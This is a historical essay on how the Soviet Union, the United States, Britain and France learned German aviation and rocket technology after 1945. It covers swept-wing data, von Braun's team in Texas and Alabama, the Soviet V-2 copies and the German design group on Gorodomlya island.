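In late April 1945 a Soviet commission flew to Germany to look for aviation technology. Its members included TsAGI's deputy chief and two of its professors. They began inspecting the DVL, the German aviation research institute in Adlershof, while fighting continued in Berlin. According to Sobolev and Khazanov's *Military Trophies of the Soviet Union*, the commission questioned about 50 staff, who gave useful information about where to find documents. The institute had walled up many of its reports in the air-raid shelter, and the commission sent them all to TsAGI.

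The Soviet academician G. S. Byushgens thought the most interesting reports were those of an aerodynamicist named Göthert. They gave results for wings with different angles of sweep at different Mach numbers, and estimated how sweep affected the speed at which drag began to rise. They covered only subsonic speeds. The Western Allies had most of the supersonic research, which came from Göttingen. Göthert probably went west too, since a Bernhard Göthert represented the US Air Force in discussions about wind tunnels at Langley in December 1948.

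Some scientists at TsAGI were sceptical of the captured data, as Theodorsen had been of Jones's work. A few saw its importance, and a large team under Khristianovich and V. V. Struminsky then did its own theoretical work and experiments.

NASA's wartime history gives the Germans less credit. It says that TsAGI compared straight and swept wings, decided that all future Soviet jet fighters should have swept ones, and showed the value of its wartime research with the MiG-15, the fighter that surprised Western air forces in Korea. TsAGI certainly had the equipment and theory to do this. But if it had already settled on swept wings on its own, its scientists would hardly have doubted Göthert's results, and a Soviet academician had little reason to exaggerate what his country owed to German reports. The most likely explanation is that TsAGI learned from the reports what to investigate and its own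 staff did the remaining work.

Soviet officials also got more information from German specialists without taking them out of Germany. From the summer of 1945 they gathered more than 1,000 specialists at factories and institutes there and asked them to write accounts of their earlier work. Soviet engineers read these accounts and sent back new questions. This process produced 160 reports. By contrast, a British manufacturer with questions about a BIOS report had to ask for permission to make another trip.

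Alexei Shakhurin, the minister in charge of the aircraft industry, still wanted the German specialists themselves. That summer he asked the party leadership to set up a special organisation for them, either in Germany or in the Soviet Union, because of the great knowledge they had built up. He also wanted to stop them from going to the United States or Britain. But he proposed isolating them from Soviet research organisations, which would have prevented the daily contact through which people pick up tacit knowledge. He seems to have expected the Germans to produce designs and results for Soviet engineers to use.

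### Learning from engines and aircraft

Hardware is often harder to learn from than a wind-tunnel chart. An engineer can measure a turbine blade and a chemist can identify the metals in it, but neither can tell directly from the blade how the maker cast and heat-treated the alloy. One blade also doesn't show how far its dimensions can vary before the engine fails. To find that out, the engineer has to measure many blades or run copies until they break. But he can compare his engine with a working one, so he can tell when he has got something wrong.

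Soviet factories had built 140 engines of two German jet types by the end of 1945, although they may have used some captured parts. The Soviet Union also acquired two British jet engines soon after the war, the Rolls-Royce Nene and Derwent. According to NASA's wartime history, this acquisition was fortuitous, and Soviet jet researchers were well placed to benefit from both the British engines and the German technology. They had been working on jet propulsion since 1942, though they were behind the Germans and the British.

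The Americans had trouble even flying their captured aircraft without German help. Bob Strobell, a fighter pilot, took charge of nearly 30 Me 262s in various states of repair at Lechfeld, in Bavaria. He recruited American pilots and crew chiefs but relied on Germans to get the jets into the air. His team then worked out how to fly them by trial and error and took them to Cherbourg for shipping. The Germans' help was essential at the start, but a good mechanic could learn from it quickly.

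### What the receivers already knew

For both Boeing and TsAGI, experts in the subject chose the papers, and they knew what their colleagues at home needed. The American microfilm programme, by contrast, sent home thousands of pages that nobody had indexed. The result the experts wanted also fit on a chart of drag against speed for several angles of sweep. Such a chart means the same thing in Seattle as in Berlin, and an engineer with a wind tunnel can check it in a few weeks.

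Someone who believes that know-how was essential can accept all this and still argue that the papers gave Boeing a result its engineers already had the skill to use. Schairer could explain sweepback in a few sentences because his colleagues had spent years designing bombers and testing models. He did not explain in the letter how to build a thin wing that would bend without breaking, or when to trust a measurement taken near the speed of sound.

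Producing a chart of wind tunnel data could take a great deal of skill. In the late 1940s, engineers at Langley were trying to get smooth airflow through the speed of sound by cutting slots in the walls of a tunnel. They had a theory and results from a smaller model, but could not work out the right shape for the slots from these alone. Three of them spent seven months adjusting the slots by hand. A larger tunnel at the same laboratory was ready only three months after the first, partly because its staff could learn about the slots directly from their colleagues. At Wright Field in Ohio, American staff were reluctant to work with the German recruits until one of the Germans looked at a malfunctioning wind tunnel and soon had it running perfectly.

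A specialist could also help with problems that nobody had thought of in 1945. In 1951 Richard Whitcomb, a young engineer at Langley, was trying to understand why aircraft met so much drag near the speed of sound. Busemann, who worked there by then, told colleagues at a meeting to think like pipe-fitters and picture the air as pipes running over the aircraft. A few weeks later, while picturing this, Whitcomb realised that the drag depended on the combined cross-section of the wings and fuselage, so designers could reduce it by narrowing the fuselage where the wings joined it. No captured report could have contained Busemann's advice, because he was responding to work that Langley was doing at the time. But Whitcomb needed only a remark from him, and had already been studying high-speed airflow for years.

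Boeing probably could use the German papers because of its own know-how, but this still means that a country whose engineers already have the skill can take the papers without bringing over the Germans. The explanation becomes circular if people infer know-how only from the outcome, saying that a company which succeeded with papers must have had it and one which failed must have lacked it. We should therefore judge a receiver by what it could do before the papers arrived. Boeing was clearly competent by that standard, since it had a fast wind tunnel and was already designing a jet bomber.

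Courtaulds, however, still needed the technicians from Dormagen, even though it was an established textile company. This was probably because a chemical plant depends on many settings that have to work together, while the advantage of a swept wing comes from one angle.

The V-2 was more like the chemical plant. Its engine, guidance and structure all had to work on the same flight, and no single chart explained how to build them. American rocket engineers were also further behind than Boeing had been, because they had never built an engine nearly as large as the V-2's. So Boeing's success with a few pages of German data is weak evidence that the rocket engineers could have managed with only papers and captured rockets.

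## The view that know-how belongs to teams rather than individuals

In March 1946, officials at France's economics ministry advised against bringing German scientists to France. They argued that a scientist relied on the people around him, and that one who had lost his usual surroundings was "practically sterile" until he had built up new contacts among French colleagues. According to O'Reagan, who found their report in the French archives, they also expected a whole laboratory to produce far less after a move and to be hard to fit into the French economy.

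Two weeks later, the committee that coordinated French scientific intelligence discussed the report. Its head, de Saint Paul, said that researchers work in teams, and that it was pointless to hope a few technicians could carry on properly once they had left their institute. The typist underlined the remark about teams in the minutes.

The French officials made two claims. The first was that technicians lose much of their value when they leave their team, a problem that a country could solve by moving the whole team. The second was that even a whole laboratory loses value when it moves, which would mean that foreigners had to learn from the Germans in Germany.

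The remark about sterile scientists is too strong, since the aerodynamicist Adolf Busemann was still useful after he moved to Langley. But the laboratory there already studied high-speed flight, so he quickly had the new contacts that the French officials thought a displaced scientist needed.

### What the French did

The ministry doubted that German research would survive a move, so it wanted France to control the laboratories in their existing locations. The CNRS, the French state research organisation, proposed placing French trainees in them. The trainees would complete their education under German scientists while monitoring the Germans' work. They would then bring German skills back to France, where they already had contacts and could be hired without embarrassment.

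In December 1946 a committee argued over whom to send. One member wanted only people who had finished their training, because younger ones might learn "more than just techniques" from the Germans. Another suggested people about halfway through their training.

The organisers were disappointed within months. The Germans saw the trainees as agents of the occupation and did not confide in them, so the trainees learned little about science or secret plans. In October 1947 a French general said the scheme had no real value as a means of control. O'Reagan thinks it probably still gave the trainees useful experience and contacts, but admits that the benefit is hard to measure. This is a more modest claim than the one in the later summary of his views, which rated the French method above the British and American reports. The scheme is a poor test of whether newcomers can pick up a team's know-how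 by working beside it, because the Germans had good reason to keep these newcomers at a distance.

Meanwhile, the French armed forces had hired about 800 German technical staff by November 1946. A group under Henri Moreau, a professor who wanted to recreate the V-2, collected pieces of the rockets around Paris, then inspected the plants where the Germans had built and tested them, and finally hired at least 123 people who had worked at Peenemünde. That is close to the number the US Army took in its first round, so France too was relying on a group rather than a few lone experts.

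The French did leave one laboratory where it was. They had considered moving it deep into France, but instead made it a joint Franco-German research institute at Saint-Louis, near the German border. O'Reagan cites the French historian Gérard Bossuat, who credits Franco-German cooperation with much of the success in modernising French weapons. That supports working with Germans, but we can't tell from it whether the laboratory would have done worse after a move.

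### Why a missile needs a team

The engineers who design a missile's engine, tanks and guidance depend on each other's figures. Suppose the engine group expects a load of 100 units on the wall of a fuel tank, but passes on 110 to be safe. The group that calculates the flight path adds another tenth, and so do the tank's designers. The tank is now a third stronger than necessary, and the extra metal shortens the missile's range. People who have worked together for years know whose figures already include a margin. They could write this down, but only if they realised that a newcomer would not know it.

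Testing creates similar problems. In February 1952 Kurt Debus, who ran launches for von Braun's group, proposed classifying every part of a missile as "parallel" or "series". If a parallel part fails, another can take over its work, but if a series part fails, the whole missile fails. Suppose a missile has 100 series parts, each of which works 99.9 per cent of the time, and that they fail independently of each other. Then:

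chance that the missile works = 0.999 × 0.999 × ... (100 times) = 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The Army wanted its Redstone missile to be more than 90 per cent reliable. Even this standard would barely have met that target, and a real missile has far more than 100 parts that can ruin a flight. When a launch failed, the engineers had to work out which part was to blame, and a fault in one group's part might have come from another group's decision.

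*Power to Explore* (Dunar and Waring, 1999), a history of the NASA centre that von Braun's group became, reports that each laboratory there had to deal with any problem in its speciality, whether or not it was formally in charge. Konrad Dannenberg, a veteran of the group, said that a laboratory could not sit in the corner until something went wrong and then say "I told you so". For the guidance system of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, one laboratory designed the processors and built prototypes, and IBM manufactured the versions that flew. A second laboratory tested them, a third worked out the equations, and a fourth simulated flights on its computers.

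### Von Braun's group in Texas

Von Braun put research, testing and production in one place at Peenemünde, partly because no German company knew how to make large rockets. Few of the physicists, chemists and engineers he hired had worked on rockets before. They learned the subject together over hundreds of test firings.

In 1945 von Braun told the Americans that he could not manage with fewer than 520 people. Colonel Holger Toftoy, who wanted the group for the US Army, had asked for permission to bring 300 and was allowed 100. Von Braun then helped cut the list to 127 and kept it a cross-section of his organisation. He was trying to find work for his staff, which gave him an obvious reason to ask for 520. But he would not have needed a cross-section if he had thought that only a few brilliant individuals mattered.

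Von Braun crossed the Atlantic that September with six colleagues. The six went to Maryland to help sort and translate the papers from Peenemünde, while he went to Fort Bliss, an army base at El Paso in Texas. Most of the others had joined him by the spring of 1946. The captured V-2s were in poor condition. Soldiers had packed the parts in Germany, moved them from ship to train to lorry, and left them in the open desert at White Sands, a firing range in New Mexico. The Germans reassembled the rockets with General Electric, the main contractor, and launched the first on 16 April 1946. According to Dunar and Waring, 45 of the 68 V-2s fired were successful.

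These launches provide little evidence about whether know-how belongs to teams or individuals. People who had built V-2s in Germany could still launch them in New Mexico, but a smaller group might have managed it too. The Army also had the specialists, their papers and their rockets, so we can't tell which of these it could have done without.

The group developed very little of its own in Texas. In 1947 von Braun and two colleagues proposed an engine with 200 tons of thrust, seven or eight times the V-2's, but the money ran out and the Army cancelled the project. The Germans mostly advised the Army, the Navy and private contractors on other people's work.

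In Texas, the German specialists lived in converted barracks behind a fence, at first without their families, and spent their free time together, hiking and playing chess. One American called them "a president and 124 vice presidents". Dunar and Waring think the Germans began to see themselves as a team there. Neufeld, the rocket historian, told Dunar and Waring that he had found no equivalent of the word "team" in use at Peenemünde. So some of what people later admired as Peenemünde's teamwork may have begun in Texas.

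### Redstone, Explorer and Saturn

In the spring of 1950 the Army moved the group to Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama, where the Army had made munitions during the war. Several hundred other civilians and 500 soldiers went too. Within months the group had approval to develop the Redstone missile, which had a range of 250 miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Some of the Germans saw it as another redesign of the V-2. The next missile was the Jupiter, which the Army wanted to reach 1,500 miles.

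The group first launched a research rocket called the Jupiter-C in September 1956. Von Braun was sure it could put a satellite into orbit, but the Defense Department had given that job to Vanguard, a Navy project. The department sent observers to the launch to make sure the Army did not put something into orbit anyway. In November 1957, after the Soviet Union had launched two satellites, the department gave the Army permission to launch one. Vanguard exploded on its launch pad in December. On 31 January 1958, 84 days after the Army received permission, a Jupiter-C carried Explorer 1, the first American satellite, into orbit.

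Von Braun asked *Time* magazine what corporation could have done the same. But the group had already been flying the rocket for more than a year, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California had developed the satellite, and James Van Allen of the University of Iowa had supplied instruments. The method also didn't always succeed, and by October 1958 the group had lost three of the six satellites it had tried to launch with this type of rocket.

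By then it was also working on the Saturn rockets. The first, the Saturn I, had eight engines side by side, and the Saturn V was much larger.

### Building and testing in-house

At Huntsville the group still did its own building and testing, as it had in Germany. Gerhard Reisig, one of its engineers, recalled in 1989 that "we more or less continued Peenemünde". The historian Brian Crim quotes him in *Wernher von Braun's "Rocket Team" and America's Military-Industrial Complex* (Library of Social Science), an essay critical of the group.

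When the Army invited companies to bid for the Redstone, none did, and the Defense Department had to persuade Chrysler to take the job. The Huntsville laboratories designed and built the first 17 missiles, trained Chrysler's staff, and only then handed over the work. When a contractor asked for $75,000 to build a stand for testing engines, Karl Heimburg, the head of the test laboratory, had his own people build one with $1,000 worth of materials. (A former colleague pointed out that the comparison was unfair, because the $1,000 did not include wages.)

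Even when companies did most of the manufacturing, the group watched them closely. The Air Force had assigned 8 officials to oversee the contract for the Centaur rocket, and Huntsville assigned 140 when it took over. Its engineers once showed the head of NASA a rag they had found inside a rocket engine to explain why they did not trust contractors. They often retested parts that the manufacturer had already tested, and testing accounted for half the cost of the Saturn project.

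Part of this came from the US Army, which had been making weapons in its own arsenals since the nineteenth century. Heimburg said that German technical colleges admitted only people with practical experience, so German engineers were used to working with their hands, which suited the Army well. Von Braun feared that his team would decay under the Air Force, which left much more to contractors. The French officials would probably have agreed, since they also thought a good team depended on its surroundings.

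### One in fifty

In July 1960 the group moved from the Army to NASA and became the Marshall Space Flight Center. Dunar and Waring count 100 Germans and 4,570 Americans, so Germans were about 2 per cent of the staff less than a year before President Kennedy committed the country to landing on the Moon.

The Germans had much more influence than that number suggests. According to a presentation by the Marshall Retirees (2023), the directors of the engineering laboratories were German. At first the middle managers were German too, but Americans joined them as the staff grew. About 75 more Germans came to Huntsville between 1951 and 1959. With the original 127, that makes about 200 in all, around half of whom must have left by 1960.

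Many of the Americans came straight from university, and others came because the Army drafted them during the Korean War. In 1951 the Army pulled James Kingsbury, an electrical engineer, out of a unit bound for Korea, and his first job in Huntsville was to turn a chemical weapons warehouse into a laboratory. He later ran the centre's science and engineering. William Lucas, who as a graduate student had heard about the missile work from a professor, became the centre's director.

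Most of the Germans' influence was gone by about 1970. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Marshall Space Flight Center*, many of the original group retired or took lesser posts during staff cuts in the late 1960s, and von Braun left for Washington in 1970. The centre still developed the space shuttle's propulsion system, so the know-how cannot have belonged only to the people who came from Germany. Their American colleagues had worked beside them for up to twenty years and had learned at least enough to carry on. They did not keep every habit, though, and Lucas thought NASA's decision to reduce testing in the 1970s was one of its costliest mistakes.

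### Was the team as good as its reputation?

Much of this history comes from people who had reason to praise the group. Critics describe a "Huntsville school" of historians, including von Braun and several colleagues, that concentrated on technical successes. Dunar and Waring wanted to cover politics and society too. Some veterans who reviewed their draft objected, and the centre cancelled their contract for a time. Dunar and Waring still relied heavily on interviews with veterans, who tended to think their own way of working was best.

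Crim accepts that von Braun was a talented manager but doubts that his group was "the best and the brightest". He relies on a report by Walter Jessel, a Jewish refugee from Frankfurt who had become an American intelligence officer. In June 1945 the Army sent Jessel to Bavaria to separate the real technicians in the group from the Nazi hangers-on. Jessel found that most of the group had come from engineering schools and industry, and he thought little of what the schools had taught under the Nazis. Few of the men were confident they could make their own way, "in Germany or elsewhere". Jessel thought this gave von Braun and General Dornberger complete power over them.

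Jessel's report is good evidence that the group did not consist of geniuses, but it is consistent with the view that their skill was collective. An engineer who had learned one part of a new kind of machine alongside the people who knew the other parts might well doubt that anybody would want him on his own. Jessel had also been a journalist, so he probably judged the men's politics better than their engineering. The group also turned out not to need Dornberger, who went to work for an aircraft company in Buffalo.

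Other critics complained that the group over-engineered its rockets. Reisig replied that the first Saturn V had gone up "like a candle" because of this alleged over-engineering. It's a reasonable defence, but a successful launch can't show that a lighter or cheaper rocket would have failed.

NASA's early dealings with the group are more convincing evidence, because its officials were not admirers. In September 1958 a staff member warned T. Keith Glennan, the first head of NASA, that the aircraft industry considered the arsenal system "hopelessly outmoded". He advised Glennan to make clear that NASA wanted the people and facilities at Huntsville but not their way of doing business. By mid-October Glennan had asked the Army for more than half of von Braun's organisation. He evidently thought these people were worth having even though his staff disliked their methods.

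### How much was money?

Crim also points out that the United States gave the group resources that Germany could never have sustained during the war. The group's record in Texas and Alabama supports him and shows that keeping a team together was not enough. Von Braun had much the same people in both places, but they produced no large new missile in Texas and several in Alabama. After 1950 they had a missile of their own to build, far more American staff and, eventually, much more money.

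The Redstone missile is better evidence for the team view than the Saturn V, which had a huge budget and thousands of American engineers working on it. The Korean War led the Army to cut the Redstone's funds, which was one reason von Braun's group did so much of the work itself. The group still built a missile that no company had offered to build and taught Chrysler how to make it. But the Redstone does not prove that the team had to be German, and American teams built the Atlas and Thor missiles without von Braun's group.

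To separate the value of the team from that of its members, we would need to see what the same engineers could do working separately with equally generous funding. Nobody tried this with von Braun's group. The Soviet Union did divide its German rocket specialists among several institutes, but they worked under compulsion, so a difference in results might have nothing to do with the division.

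## The view that Soviet rocket engineers needed German help only briefly

In September 1948, less than two years after the deportation, Soviet crews began launching the R-1, a Soviet-built copy of the V-2, with no Germans at the range. Boris Chertok, who had run much of the joint work in Germany, wrote a four-volume memoir, *Rockets and People*, that presents Soviet rocketry as developing on its own path from the start of the Cold War. The historian Asif Siddiqi, who edited the English edition, is more moderate. He thinks the Germans were an essential catalyst in 1945 and 1946, when they saved Soviet engineers a great deal of time, but had little influence after 1947.

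Both men accept that captured papers and hardware were not enough. But if they are right, a country with good engineers can learn what it needs from foreign specialists in a couple of years and then do without them.

### What Soviet engineers already knew

The Soviet government had funded rocket research since 1921, and in the early 1930s its engineers were about level with Germany's. A team under Valentin Glushko built more than 100 experimental engines. Stalin's purge then did great damage to this work. The police arrested Glushko and Sergei Korolev, later the chief designer of Soviet missiles, and the state executed Georgy Langemak, whose rockets were the basis for the army's Katyusha launchers.

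By 1944 Korolev was working on rocket boosters for aircraft in a secret police design bureau for imprisoned engineers. There he proposed two missiles, the larger with a range of 115 km. Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* calls them comparable to the V-2, but a V-2 could fly about 300 km and Korolev's missiles existed only on paper. The book later says that the V-2 was far ahead of anything the Soviet Union had built or even planned during the war.

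Soviet engineers first handled pieces of a V-2 in August 1944, after their army captured the area around the German test range at Dębica, Poland. A search team flew a combustion chamber, parts of the tanks and other scrap to Moscow, where a small group code-named Raketa ("missile") spent two months studying the parts. The group included Chertok, Vasily Mishin and Nikolai Pilyugin, who all rose to senior posts in the missile programme. They worked out the rocket's layout from the pieces and calculated its trajectories. The group's head recommended copying the rocket, but the aviation minister consulted the leading aircraft designers, who saw no military use for rockets in the near future. He broke up the group that November.

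A few capable engineers could work out from wreckage, without Germans or documents, what kind of machine they had, but they were still far from being able to build one. Georgy Tyulin, an artillery officer who was studying German weapons at the time, recalled telling his superior that they knew practically nothing about the missile except that it flew. But when several members of the Raketa group went to Germany in 1945, they already had a good idea of what to look for.

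### Fifteen months in Thuringia

Chertok reached Nordhausen in mid-July 1945, two weeks after the Americans left. He moved into the villa in nearby Bleicherode where von Braun had recently lived, and set up an institute with 12 Germans to restore the V-2's control system. They called it RABE, from the German words for rocket construction and development. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet rocket research in Germany after World War II*, the institute soon hired dozens of engineers who lived nearby, but few of them had worked on rockets.

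The Americans had taken most of the Peenemünde veterans. Chertok therefore sent agents across the zonal border to offer them good pay and the chance to stay in Germany. One tried to reach von Braun, but American soldiers escorted the agent back. The main recruit was Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's flight control, who came over in September. Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* reports historians' suggestions that he had left-wing views and did not want a minor part in von Braun's team. Chertok told the magazine that the main reason was that Gröttrup, and even more his wife Irmgard, wanted to stay in Germany.

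Gröttrup got his own bureau, and one of his first tasks was to write a technical history of Peenemünde. Chertok considered it the most complete and objective account of the work there. Gröttrup also told the Russians a good deal about which firms had supplied parts for the V-2, and put them in touch with specialists in the western zones. Much of this was information he could write down, so a well-prepared interrogator might have got it without employing him.

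Documents were harder to find. The Americans had taken most of the Peenemünde papers, and many of the key ones on the control system were missing. Mishin tracked down an archive in Prague. RussianSpaceWeb describes the archive as incomplete and lacking general drawings. But Chertok says in *The Institute Nordhausen*, a chapter of his memoirs, that it helped a bureau at Sömmerda start reconstructing the full set.

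Early in 1946 Soviet officials merged RABE with the separate groups working on engines, assembly and drawings. General Lev Gaidukov became director of the new Institute Nordhausen and Korolev its chief engineer. By October the institute had 733 Soviet specialists and between 5,000 and 7,000 Germans. The German total overstates the number of rocket experts. In May 1946 the assembly plant at Kleinbodungen employed 330 Germans, of whom 277 were mechanics and workers. RABE employed 300, and only 21 of them had a doctorate or an engineering diploma.

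Many of the Soviet staff had come to learn. Georgy Stepan, a young specialist from an instrument factory, knew nothing about the hydraulic devices that moved a V-2's control surfaces. Chertok recalls that Stepan learned how they worked, and enough of the theory to continue the work on his own at NII-88, outside Moscow. Army officers came every day to work in the laboratories and watch tests. One of them, Aleksandr Nosov, later directed the testing of the R-7, the missile that launched the first satellite.

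Pilyugin thought the hardest thing to learn was how to make the instruments. When Korolev accused him of neglecting the rest of the missile, he answered that any Soviet aircraft factory could rivet the body as well as the Germans could, but the Soviets still didn't know how to make the instruments or control the flight.

The gyroscopes showed that he was right. A V-2 carried spinning gyroscopes that held their direction when the rocket turned, so the control system could detect when it strayed off course. Siemens had guaranteed the precision of the originals. In the spring of 1946 the Russians ordered copies from Carl Zeiss in Jena, whose engineers said they could reproduce anything Siemens had made, and by September the Russians had 20 sets. Two of the German specialists, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, complained that the copies would be less precise. Chertok admits that he and his colleagues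 paid little attention and that flight tests later proved the two men right. Zeiss was one of the best makers of precision instruments in the world and had instructions to work from, but it could not quite match Siemens, which had the experience.

The Germans at Bleicherode had begun to worry about their future. Manfred Bornemann, a German historian whom Chertok quotes, wrote that the Russians asked for more and more data as the rocket took shape. In August 1946 the armaments minister, Dmitry Ustinov, came to the institute and told the Soviet engineers to reproduce the German missile accurately before making their own. Some of the engineers had found faults in it and wanted to improve it. Korolev and Mishin had already begun to study a version with twice the range, which became the R-2.

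### How much was left to learn

By October 1946 the institute had assembled between a dozen and 25 V-2s. It had largely restored the drawings, begun translating them into Russian, and fitted out two trains for launching missiles from open steppe. Most of the men who later ran the Soviet missile programme had spent months beside Germans who were willing to answer their questions. British chemical firms had wanted a similar arrangement, with their own engineers at the German plant, but got only short visits. Most of the technology transfer probably took place at the institute, before the Soviet authorities deported anyone.

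Chertok was in favour of taking the Germans east, although he had worked hard to build good relations with them. He told Smithsonian magazine that the joint work had achieved a lot, but that he "considered it necessary to continue in Russia for some period of time." Korolev opposed the move because he wanted to build his own team and saw the Germans as potential competitors.

During 1947 the Germans at NII-88 helped prepare the Russian documents for the V-2 and organise production in the institute's experimental plant. Another 23 Germans went to Glushko's engine bureau at Khimki, on the edge of Moscow. RussianSpaceWeb reports that they held senior posts in the workshops, in oxygen production and at the test stand. Glushko was not keen on German help, so he probably gave them these jobs because he lacked enough experienced Soviet staff.

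### Two missiles off course

In the autumn of 1947 Soviet and German engineers launched 11 V-2s from Kapustin Yar, a new range on the steppe north of the Caspian Sea. Anatoly Zak, who writes RussianSpaceWeb, describes the first two flights in *Tests of the A-4 rocket in Kapustin Yar*. The first rocket flew 207 km on 18 October and came down about 30 km left of its target. It left no large crater, so it had probably broken up in the air. Two days later the second flew 231 km and missed by 181 km, which means it was more than 40 degrees off course.

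Gröttrup sent for two colleagues from NII-88, probably Magnus and Hoch, whom other accounts credit with finding the fault. On the flight to the range, their security escort tried to get them drunk so that they would not work out its location.

Chertok explains the fault in the second volume of his memoirs. Each gyroscope sent out a voltage that depended on how far the rocket had turned, and an amplifier used this voltage to move the control surfaces. Magnus and Hoch put the instruments on a vibrating table in a laboratory carriage and found that the rocket's vibration could produce a false signal strong enough to drown out the true one. They put an electrical filter between the gyroscope and the amplifier. A rocket turns slowly, so the true signal changes slowly, while vibration makes the voltage change rapidly. The filter passed only the slow changes, and the next rocket stayed close to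 its course. Ustinov was so pleased that the 13 Germans at the range got a bonus of 15,000 roubles each.

This kind of fault is hard to find. A review on the website Fourmilab of Chertok's second volume points out that after a failure engineers have only the radio measurements and the wreckage to go on. The drawings would not have helped much either, because they would not show a filter that the original instruments may not have needed.

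Neither Magnus nor Hoch had worked on the V-2 during the war, so they did not remember the answer from Peenemünde. They understood gyroscopes and control systems, and they had known for a year that the copies were inferior. A Soviet gyroscope expert might have found the same fault, though perhaps not in a few days. The episode shows that a year after the deportation the Russians still needed good engineers who knew these instruments. It is weaker evidence that they needed anyone who had built V-2s in Germany.

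### The R-1

The first R-1, launched on 17 September 1948, also went off course. This time no Germans were there to help. Soviet engineers dealt with the problem themselves, and on 10 October an R-1 flew successfully.

Chertok's case rests largely on these flights, which show that the Soviet team could now build a large missile, launch it and recover from a failure. But the team might not have reached this point alone. The R-1 was a copy of the V-2, and the Germans had helped with the V-2's documents and production methods. The Soviet engineers had also watched two Germans track down a control fault at the same range a year earlier.

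### The island

On 31 August 1946, seven weeks before the deportation, Ustinov signed a secret order creating a branch of NII-88 on Gorodomlya, a small island in Lake Seliger about 200 miles north-west of Moscow. Zak writes in *History of the Gorodomlya Island* that its purpose was to employ German rocket engineers while keeping them apart from the institute's main work. The authorities sent 73 specialists straight there in 1946 and gradually moved the others from the Moscow suburbs. By the beginning of 1949, all but two of the 172 Germans working for the armaments ministry were on the island.

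A barbed-wire fence ran around the island's whole shore, and guards watched the two piers. The Germans planted gardens and built a tennis court. Every two weeks or so, groups of wives could go shopping with an escort in the town across the lake, where stallholders raised their prices when the women came. In spring, melting ice could cut off the island for weeks.

The branch was a decent place for theoretical work, with a wind tunnel, an electronics laboratory and a stand for firing engines. But it had no network of suppliers on the mainland, and the Germans could not build and fly the missiles they designed. They sent all their work to NII-88 and heard very little about what the Soviet engineers were doing.

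### The G-1

The Germans' first design in the Soviet Union, begun around June 1947, was a greatly improved V-2 called the G-1. The V-2 had separate tanks inside an outer shell that carried the stresses of flight. In the G-1, the tanks themselves formed the outer wall, with only a thin partition between the fuel and the liquid oxygen, which saved the weight of the shell. The V-2 was also supposed to stay in one piece until it hit the ground, so its whole body had to survive the heat and pressure of falling back into thick air. The G-1's warhead would separate after the engine stopped, so the body did not need to survive the fall and could be much lighter.

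In September 1947 about 60 Soviet officials, officers and scientists came to NII-88 to review the G-1. Korolev's group was already working on the R-2, so his deputy Mishin was reviewing a competitor. He was generally positive but said that Soviet factories would find the R-2 easier to make. The R-2 was a more cautious design that still had its oxygen tank inside a protective casing. The reviewers approved the G-1 but asked for more detailed work before anyone built it.

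Korolev had a rival design, and he also had a practical grievance, since some of the institute's engineers had to help the Germans with their calculations. By the second review, in December 1948, his R-2 had official approval. Like the Germans' G-1, it had a warhead that separated in flight. Zak says the Germans proposed this first, but Korolev had begun studying the R-2 in 1946, while he was still working alongside Germans, so it is hard to say whose idea it was.

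At that review one of Korolev's deputies, Konstantin Bushuyev, said that the G-1 was less innovative than the Germans claimed. Yuri Pobedonostsev, a senior engineer at the institute, thought the Germans deserved praise for making actual components with so little equipment. Gröttrup told the meeting that continuing would be pointless unless the Germans could build and test the missile, but nobody gave them permission to do so.

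### The G-4

In April 1949 Ustinov visited the island and asked for a missile that could carry three tonnes for 3,000 km. He did not tell the Germans that Korolev's group was working to the same requirement. They considered about ten arrangements, some with several stages, and chose a single rocket in the shape of a slim cone, the G-4. The reason it might have flown so far is clear from the basic equation of rocketry, which ignores gravity and air resistance:

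speed gained = exhaust speed × ln (mass at launch ÷ mass when the propellant has gone)

A V-2 weighed about 13 tonnes at launch and 4 with its tanks empty, so the logarithm is ln (13 ÷ 4), or about 1.2. For the G-4, the weights were about 71 and 7 tonnes, so the logarithm is ln (71 ÷ 7), or about 2.3. With the same exhaust speed, the G-4 would gain roughly twice as much speed as a V-2 while carrying a warhead three times as heavy. Its engine was also meant to run at a high pressure, 60 atmospheres, which would raise the exhaust speed.

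The G-4's cone shape was meant to keep it steady in the air without the V-2's large fins. It would steer by swivelling its whole engine up to four degrees, while the V-2 used graphite vanes in the exhaust. Walter McDougall, a historian of the space race, called the G-4 the most advanced rocket design of its time. The warhead took up three of the seven tonnes, leaving four for the tanks, the engine and everything else. Nobody built a G-4, so nobody tested whether four tonnes was enough.

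Few of the people who designed the G-4 had worked at Peenemünde. Irmgard Gröttrup's diary records that her husband, Helmut, thought this an advantage because they were not attached to the shape of the V-2, and that he expected von Braun to find it harder to try something new. Helmut Gröttrup had assembled a largely new group since 1945, and within about four years it was producing original work. This is some evidence against the view that Germany's rocket skill belonged to the Peenemünde team, although Gröttrup, who led the group, knew Peenemünde well.

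The Soviets were genuinely interested in the G-4. A commission took away all the preliminary drawings in July 1949. Korolev, who normally avoided the Germans, apparently visited with Ustinov in October, and the Germans kept receiving questions about details through the following year. Gröttrup expected an invitation to discuss the design at NII-88 but never received one.

### Going home

In April 1950 Ustinov decided to wind down advanced missile work on the island. Young Soviet engineers arrived to work beside the Germans, and Gröttrup began to call himself a "walking dictionary". That December an official asked for a missile that burned its fuel with nitric acid, which the army could store in the tanks longer than liquid oxygen. Gröttrup refused, saying the tests would endanger people's health. The group had been discussing for some time how to get out of missile work.

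Hoch agreed to take over, which made him unpopular. Four days later the authorities moved him and five of his supporters to Moscow to work on anti-aircraft missiles. Chertok told Smithsonian magazine that Hoch could have become one of the Soviet chief designers if he had not died early.

The least qualified technicians left for Germany first, in 1951. Most of the others followed in June 1952, and the Gröttrups left in November 1953. Their long isolation limited what they could tell the West. The CIA interviewed many of them, and Siddiqi (2008), in *Soviet Rocket Man was Known in the West*, reports that their knowledge of leading Soviet figures ended in the early 1950s. The Germans generally agreed that Korolev was the most talented engineer-designer at NII-88. They had little reason to flatter a rival who had helped to keep their missiles from being built, so their praise is good evidence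 that Soviet engineers did not depend on them for talent.

### The argument over the R-7

The R-7 was the first intercontinental ballistic missile. After three disastrous tests, Korolev's team badly needed a success on 21 August 1957, as Kokonos and Johnson (2019) describe in *The Forgotten Rocketeers*. That day's test succeeded, and in October an R-7 put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit.

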